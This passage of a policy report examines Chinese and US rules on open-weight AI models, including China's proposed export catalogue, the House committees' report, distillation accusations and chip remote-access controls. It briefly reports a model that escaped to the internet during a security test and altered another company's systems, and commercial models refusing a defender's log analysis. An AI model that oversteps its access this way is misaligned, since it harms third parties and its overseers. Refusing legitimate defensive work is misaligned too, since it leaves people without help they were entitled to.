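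China has already used a different law to block an American company's purchase of an AI company. Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was independent again. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine *South Reviews*, Rong (2026) argues that the case helped bring about the October proposal.

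The Manus case shows that Beijing will act against a company that has already moved its headquarters abroad. But it is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat open weights, because the reviewers had a deal to cancel, whereas uploading a model to Hugging Face involves no buyer, seller or deal. To limit open releases, officials would need a rule that applies before publication, and the October proposal comes closest to one.

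### The October 2026 proposal

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries' joint Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters, information processing and chip design.

#### Which models it covers

Rong lists three conditions, any one of which would make a model restricted: training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranking among the world's ten most capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same 10^26 threshold in its Diffusion Framework. The controls would cover the weights, source code and other core parts of restricted models (Stan, 2026, *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*).

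Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, so the ranking test covers a smaller model that the size test would miss. Under the ranking test, a model could also stop being controlled when stronger models, possibly American ones, push it out of the top ten.

The ministries would also restrict any model trained on "important data", whatever its size, and prohibit any model trained on "core data". Both are categories of sensitive information in China's data-security law, and core data is the most sensitive. The ministries would prohibit technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities with it.

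#### How it treats each way of reaching foreign users

The Commerce Ministry said in an interview that CCTV News published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the effect on companies depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The same test would apply to a restricted model.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
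| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence needed |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The first row describes the opposite of what the US government did in June, when it treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export. The ministry also dropped, at least for now, the broad limits on foreign access that officials reportedly discussed in July.

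The rule in the second row is stricter than American law, under which a company needs no export licence to publish weights. A Chinese company would have to apply for one first, though the ministry promises to grant it almost immediately. That promise probably doesn't cover models trained on core data, because companies cannot get licences for prohibited technology.

The controls would restrict closed models most. Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install ERNIE 5.0 in a foreign bank's data centre, but could get an automatic one if it published the weights. CSIS criticised the American Diffusion Framework for creating the same incentive to publish. The incentive fits China's official policy of encouraging open source, but seems at odds with the rule's aim of stopping sensitive technology from leaving the country.

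#### What is in force

The ministries took public comments on the catalogue until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the AI entries remain a proposal. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation, the news site ifeng reported.

Only the temporary registration rule took effect immediately. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. The provision on foreign control would cover a deal like the one for Manus. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must name the recipient and the destination country on the form, a requirement that suits a sale better than a public upload.

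Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translated this as the companies having "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds more like a grant of permission, but the Chinese text does not mention any rights. Neither company had commented. About two weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the 2-trillion line. The new rule did not keep China's strongest open model from the public, whatever paperwork Moonshot did.

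### Where analysts think Beijing is heading

Cheung and Wang argued in August that Beijing was converging on tiered governance. They cited the scholars' proposals, the ministry's reported talks and a July commentary by Yuyuan Tantian explaining the idea to a general audience. They did not expect a broad retreat from open weights, because openness currently serves China's interests in development and sovereignty. An engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing large models adds little risk, since few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has that hardware, already has stronger models.

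Webster, writing four days later, thought officials had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. They had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which meant they did not consider the risks of those models unacceptable. Webster expects them to step in only when dangers they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

Webster thinks dissidents' use of open models is less likely than some other events to trigger restrictions, because dissidents would still have to reach the Chinese public through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Officials could change their minds more easily if a Chinese model helped someone cause a major cyberattack, or if someone demonstrated that a model can help design a pathogen. Even then, they might order developers to remove dangerous material from training data before banning the publication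 of open models. They may also think they have time, because American laboratories have more advanced models and will probably encounter new dangers first.

The October proposal supports Cheung and Wang's view of the form Chinese rules would take. It sorts models by ability and sensitivity, and the Commerce Ministry said its exemptions reflect "graded and classified" management, the scholars' term. Its substance is closer to Webster's account. Chen would have required developers of frontier models to pass a security assessment before publishing, whereas the ministry offers them an automatic licence.

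Companies may also close their models without any order from Beijing. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind its API, which Webster attributes to business reasons, then resumed publishing its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. If a Chinese developer withholds its next flagship, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so for business reasons or on orders from Beijing.

If the ministries adopt the catalogue as drafted, they could fairly easily make the policy stricter later. Every developer of a restricted model would already have to apply before publishing, so officials could end the automatic licence and review each release. The Commerce Ministry has said it will keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. Its example was removing outdated technologies, but it could use the same procedure to tighten the rules.

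## The case for restricting Chinese open models

As of early December 2026, American companies were still allowed to download and use Chinese open models. Supporters of restrictions want the government to act before the models become too common to remove. They also argue that Chinese developers took part of the models' ability from American companies, and that every release gives dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them. The debate intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Officials in Washington discussed several restrictions but adopted none on the models themselves. The House committees that investigated Chinese models did not propose a general ban either.

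### The Huawei precedent

Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, expect Chinese AI models to repeat the history of Chinese telephone equipment. Their joint report of 20 November 2026 opens with that history. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

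The chairmen think models will be harder to trace than equipment. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model, train it further, rename it and build it into a product without mentioning its origin. When the chairmen began their investigation in April, they questioned the American company Anysphere about Composer 2, a model in its Cursor coding tool (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Anysphere had reportedly built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model.

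They also argue that the low prices may not last. According to their report, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Once customers depend on the models, developers can change the terms. Kimi K3's licence already requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially.

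The comparison with Huawei is more apt for tracing models than for removing them. The chairmen write that replacing a model can take months, while replacing Huawei's network equipment took years. A company that holds the weights under a permissive licence can also keep using them if the developer charges for the next version or Beijing withholds it, so it would depend on China mainly for improvements.

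### What Chinese developers took from American models

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had collected billions of tokens of answers since late 2024, partly through resellers that hid who was asking. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

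If this is right, Chinese models are cheap partly because American companies paid for some of the research. The chairmen also warn that a distilled model can acquire an ability without the original developer's safeguards. Distillation may also have shortened the American lead. A speaker quoted in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* estimated that the lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation.

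The advisory's evidence that distillation happened is stronger than its evidence that distillation explains the models' quality. It says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks when K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers for fine-tuning, but it must have done most of K3's training earlier. It could have drawn on older American models for that earlier training, and the advisory lists more than a dozen.

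Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and DeepSeek had published the original versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025.

### Judging models by what they can do

The third claim concerns what anyone can do with a model once its weights are public. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) argues that the United States should judge Chinese systems by their abilities, not by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model could run a better one. Remler thinks policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

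Remler's standard conflicts with the reasoning behind the 2025 Diffusion Framework, in which BIS exempted published weights partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Under that standard, BIS should have asked whether the open models were capable enough to be dangerous.

Remler sorts the dangers by what the models affect:

- In military and cyber matters, the Chinese armed forces can use the models to plan operations, and hostile states or criminals can use the published weights for attacks.
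- In what people know and believe, the Chinese state can use them for censorship and surveillance, and foreign users can absorb the Communist Party's positions from the models' answers.
- In the economy, Chinese industry can become more competitive, and other countries can come to depend on Chinese technology.

In each case, one danger comes from the Chinese state using AI and the other from Chinese models spreading abroad. Remler argues that running a model on American computers only partly addresses the danger from its spread, because this keeps data out of China but does not remove the model's political slant or security weaknesses.

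Remler judged in June that the Chinese models with public test results could handle common security tests but needed human guidance for complex attacks, and predicted that Chinese systems might no longer need that guidance at some point in 2026. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself, about as well as a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

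An American open model as capable as a Chinese one would help the same criminals, so a rule based on this danger alone should cover Amazon and Meta too. Remler's reasons for concentrating on China are political: Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and the Party treats AI as an instrument of state power. Those are reasons to keep Chinese models out of sensitive American systems, but a ban on their use by American companies would not affect a criminal abroad who has downloaded the weights.

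### Kimi K3 and Washington's response

Some officials tried to restrict Chinese models before K3 existed. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, issuing a security warning about them, and making American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also drafted rules under its powers over technology supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these efforts.

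A government committee later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). As of mid-June 2026, Commerce had not updated the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

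Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Within days Axios reported that the push for a ban had regained momentum, partly because some officials who had opposed one had left. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for distilling American models and trained on advanced chips it was not authorised to have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

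The administration avoided attacking open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind. It also reports that British and American government testers found K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. This finding weakened the case that K3 itself was an emergency, but not the case against its successors.

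On 24 July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Three days later, Moonshot published K3's weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes K3 as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In early August, the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing models before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework explicitly exempts open models once they are released.

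| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Listing of Moonshot or DeepSeek | Require a licence for American exports to them | No listing published |
| Sanctions for distillation | Penalise the companies responsible | Threatened in July, none announced |
| Liability for hosts | Make American hosts of Chinese models answer for breaches | Dropped in 2025, not adopted since |
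| Supply-chain rule | Bar American companies from hosting or using specified models | Drafted in 2025, not adopted |
| Origin labels | Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

The Entity List does not cover downloads, so Axios overstates the effect of a listing when it writes that one would effectively cut off American access to a company's models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and American coding tools have still integrated its models.

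The government's September advisory recommended ways for American AI companies to detect and frustrate distillation. In November BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips. It also added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List because they might divert chips to unauthorised users (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)). Neither measure affects Chinese models that are already public.

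### The House committees' report

Garbarino and Moolenaar's staff investigated for seven months. They requested documents and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, and reviewed the companies' internal evaluations of the models. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. Evidence from three companies can show why businesses choose Chinese models, but not how many do. The AI developers the committees consulted also compete with those models.

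The report has five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- They choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply data for training Chinese ones.
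- Beijing promotes open release to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to collect the revenue.
- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

Events have slightly weakened the second finding. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report, though it still trails the best Chinese open model.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations in five groups. The first group, on building an American alternative, includes a national open-weight initiative. The chairmen urged President Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The second group covers finding out which models companies run. The third, by far the longest, covers sharing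 information about threats and strengthening defences. The last two, on imposing costs for illicit distillation and on lasting rules and work with allies, take up about a page each.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the proposals. Companies would keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of the AI components in their products. The government would set a standard for where models may come from and systematically test Chinese ones. The strictest proposal would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An engineering company could not use Qwen on an army contract, and a power company could not use it to help run the grid, but Airbnb could probably keep using it to answer customers' questions.

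The chairmen had explained this approach in a July letter to DoorDash. They accepted that companies had practical reasons for choosing Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive and high-risk uses. The House Homeland Security Committee published the letter with *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

### Ban, bar or inform

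Reporters do not name most supporters of a general ban. One Axios source said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition.

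Remler opposes a hasty ban but would go further than the House chairmen if tests justified it. *Red Lines* recommended only testing, warnings, guidance for cloud companies and cooperation with allies, including a public risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. After K3, Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security, proposed using the test results to write binding restrictions under Commerce's supply-chain powers. Commerce used these powers in 2024 to prohibit the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in 2025 to prohibit certain Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. It could similarly prohibit one developer's models, or forbid particular uses of a defined category of models. Remler warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

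The lightest proposals would only inform buyers. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office hoped this would discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill, advancing in September, that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Remler considers labels meaningless unless the government also publishes evaluations, because a customer who learns that a chatbot runs on Qwen still does not know whether it is unsafe.

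Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that every model, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before companies can sell it in the United States. This requirement would fit Remler's emphasis on absolute ability better than a rule for Chinese models alone, but it would put new burdens on the American developers whom the House chairmen want to help.

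## The case for open release

Both the House chairmen who want to limit Chinese models and most of the people who oppose limits want better American open models. American opponents fear that restrictions would leave China to supply the models other countries build on. People in those countries often want published weights because nobody abroad can switch off a model running on their own machines. Some writers would keep open release legal but require open models to pass the same safety review as closed ones.

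### The industry letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, instead.

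The letter does not mention China, although officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese models that week. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They say customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. They accept that published weights are hard to control or trace. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared training data and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying through distillation that do not restrict ordinary use of the technique.

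Many signatories make money when open models spread. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Fireworks and Together AI host open models for customers. DoorDash, which the House committees questioned about its use of Chinese models, is on the longer list of signatories Microsoft published.

The closed developers have the opposite interest. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Both sell access to their own models and were preparing to go public. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic also had a grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3.

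OpenAI and Google nevertheless signed the letter that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American lab that had declined. OpenAI's position is unclear, since its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value.

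Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers. By the end of July, no leading American laboratory publicly supported a ban.

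### Whose models the world builds on

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes the fullest strategic case for open release. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, and many cannot rely entirely on closed ones, so they will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. The country that supplies those models will earn money from them and gain lasting influence over security and technical standards. If American developers stop releasing open models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones.

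Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, more than American models, and developers have made over 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. The essay concedes that downloads do not by themselves translate into products or revenue. They are better evidence of what developers are trying than of what governments and companies rely on.

This argument is much stronger against limits on what American companies may publish than against limits on which Chinese models Americans may use. Most of the July discussions in Washington were about limits on use. If the government barred DoorDash from using Qwen, a start-up in Nairobi could still use it, and American open developers might gain a customer. The better objections to such a rule concern the harm it would do in the United States. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios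 that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that American open releases could also make AI safer. The United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity and a strong safety research community, so it is well placed to find ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models or build in guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. It could spread those methods through its own releases and share them with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also thinks leading open models would help American diplomats, because if only China had such models, it could dismiss an American proposal for joint safety rules as an attempt to hold back its industry.

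Hedlin proposes three ways to pay for these models:

- The government would promise a fixed sum to any American laboratory that delivers an open model meeting set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars.
- Federal agencies that need to customise models and run them on their own computers would prefer American open models when buying.
- Closed laboratories would sell American open developers the right to distill their models.

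The first proposal addresses a real problem, since some open developers report that investors are wary of companies that give away their main product. But the sum far exceeds the estimated $200 million cost of training a leading open-weight model, even allowing for research, staff and failed attempts. The third proposal would give American developers a lawful version of the shortcut that the security agencies accuse Chinese companies of taking. Closed laboratories have little reason to sell it cheaply, because buyers would use it to undercut them.

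### What the government has done so far

The main federal effort is part of the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In May 2026 the Department of Energy chose Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, to supply models to its national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

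On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which will publish the weights of models for scientific research. Arcee, a small American company, is leading development of the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with help from scientists at the national laboratories. The department also invited universities and companies to supply data, tests and examples of scientific work, with the first applications due within a week.

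The department wants weights because, as *About Genesis-Science-1* explains, a laboratory may need to keep one version of a model for years, adapt it to a specialised field and run it without depending permanently on an outside API. A scientist repeating an experiment, for example, needs the same model that produced the original result.

Congress has moved more slowly. Rep. Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). On 1 September, Evans (2026) announced that a House subcommittee had passed the bill, sending it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from using American open models and develop policies to help. Commerce would also assess leading models from adversary countries for risks such as censorship, data leaks and help with weapons, and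 publish comparisons of their cost and performance with those of American models.

Neither effort comes close to producing the competitor to Qwen and Kimi that the strategic argument requires. Genesis-Science-1 is for scientists, and the largest model in Arcee's existing Trinity family has 400 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. As Evans describes it, the bill provides for studies and coordination but no money for training. The strongest American open models of late 2026, Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open, came from companies with their own commercial reasons to release them.

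### Rivals and attackers can download them too

When an American company releases a model openly, Chinese developers and criminals can use it too. Chinese laboratories, some of which started out with Meta's Llama, would gain less from American open models today because the best Chinese open model is better than any American one. But if the strategy worked and an American open model took the lead, Chinese laboratories would have more to gain from copying it.

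Just Security argues that the American advantage comes mainly from universities, investors and an ability to attract talent, none of which rivals can acquire by downloading a model. This is plausible over decades, but less reassuring if a lead of a few months in AI turns out to matter a great deal.

The letter's signatories respond to the concern about attackers by arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones used against them. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. The models refused for security reasons, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). On 27 July, Nvidia and more than 25 other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open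 models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can hurt defenders when they urgently need help. It does not show that defenders need the weights to be public, because closed developers could give vetted security teams access to less restricted models. Those teams would still need the developer's approval, though, and might not get it in time.

Amodei disputes the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The signatories' case is therefore stronger for software than for biology, because a defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it quickly.

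### Weights that nobody abroad can switch off

For countries outside the United States and China, open weights are mainly insurance against losing access to foreign closed models. European governments worried about this well before Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026, and their concern helped the French developer Mistral attract investors, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held five days after the shutdown, reports that foreign reactions centred on Washington's power to use a "kill switch" more than on what the models could do.

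According to the memo, most countries will probably seek guaranteed access to foreign models while preparing a fallback, such as a foreign open model they have modified. Few can realistically train a leading model themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI work) needed to run advanced models. China and the United States had 49 GPU-equipped regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52.

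Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative would push users toward options that are harder to oversee. Some would use unapproved tools, and others would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples involve chip controls and office rules, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen if a government restricted model weights.

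The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, but Gomes argues that even cheap access through an API sends a country's data abroad and doesn't help it learn to train or adapt models. Open weights have limits too, because a country with few advanced chips can run only the smaller models on its own machines and would have to rent foreign computers for something the size of Kimi K3.

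American restrictions could also weaken this insurance for allies. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) warns that if Washington began deciding which foreign open models its allies may use, a country that depends on an American service could find its fallback under American control too.

Singapore's national AI programme now builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Many other national plans are less advanced, and Stanford FSI finds that a lot of them lack clear funding and technical expertise.

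### Trading one dependency for another

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, supports open models but warns that adopting Chinese ones uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". A technical reason for caution, given in *Project Greenhouse* (2026), is that further training can correct the faults testers find in a foreign model but doesn't prove that no hidden faults remain.

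*Thomson* (2026), a report on building national models by continually training open ones, argues in response that the foreign starting point matters less with each round of local training, though it acknowledges that some properties from the original training may survive. The report is defending its own method, and its argument applies mainly to organisations that can afford repeated training.

Even without retraining, a country that holds a foreign model's weights depends less on its supplier than one that rents a service. If Alibaba stopped publishing, Singapore could keep using the weights it had while it looked for another supplier, though it would still rely on someone else for the next model, and probably for chips.

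The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to reduce that reliance by directing some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement towards European open developers. Under its proposal, agencies could still buy closed models where those are clearly better. Mistral's models trail the leading ones by 6 to 12 months and cost more per token, so a strict requirement to buy open models could leave hospitals and tax offices with worse tools.

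American strategists want more open models, and so do governments seeking independence, but for different reasons. Hedlin and Just Security want the United States to gain influence by supplying the world with models, while European advocates hope to escape that kind of influence. Smaller countries would do best with several competing publishers, because they could switch between them.

### The same review for open and closed models

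MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from the White House's voluntary testing framework. In one example, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, then a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because an outside tester had misconfigured the system. It then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this decision did not make the newer model less likely to misbehave, so version 1.2 should have undergone the same tests.

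A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its guardrails afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That understates the difference, since a closed developer can refuse a fine-tuning request or close an account. A reviewer could answer the objection more directly by removing an open model's guardrails before testing it. Open and closed models would then face the same standard, but a model that passes as a closed service might fail if its developer wanted to release it for download.

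Anthropic also wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. The Centre for Future Generations would tighten the conditions for release as a model's risks grow, and might let only approved researchers download the most dangerous models. Ginn, writing in the Washington Examiner, opposes requiring federal permission to publish weights and prefers transparency about serious incidents and public money for security research.

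A mandatory review would need some way to keep models that fail off the market. MacCarthy would ban them from Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies, which would keep most businesses from using them but might not stop a determined attacker. For models made in China, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with Beijing and making access to the American market conditional on passing the review. That condition would give Washington some leverage even over companies that publish their weights, because some of them, such as Moonshot, also sell API access and would have American revenue to lose.

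## The case for controlling chips, cloud access and model outputs

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but a developer must first make the model, and Chinese developers often use American technology to do it. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". Before a model is published, the American government has four such points to consider:

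- the sale of advanced chips
- the renting of those chips over the internet
- access to American models, whose answers can help train a rival
- the transfer of finished weights while they are still private

The United States restricts chip sales and, since November 2026, some chip rentals. It has no export rule written for model outputs, and it repealed its only specific control on model weights that same month.

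Controls on chips, unlike a ban on using Chinese models, would leave Airbnb and DoorDash free to run Qwen. But they are a blunt way to deal with open weights. A chip seller cannot know whether a buyer's model will be dangerous or whether the buyer will publish its weights, so the controls affect developers of closed and open models alike.

### How Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

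BIS has gradually expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, as Morrison Foerster notes, but it relaxed one part of them in January 2026. According to Compute Law Blog, the agency began to consider some direct exports to China case by case, if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and memory speed were below set limits. The TPP limit was 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers to screen the people who will use the chips remotely. Applicants must also list any remote users in China and several other countries, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment.

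BIS also looks at who owns the buyer. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country. Alibaba, for example, could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Chinese developers could still rent chips that they could not buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore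 company that BIS later put on the Entity List, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS wrote that the rule would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the press release (BIS, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the White House had forced Commerce to publish the rule.

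#### What counts as significant computing

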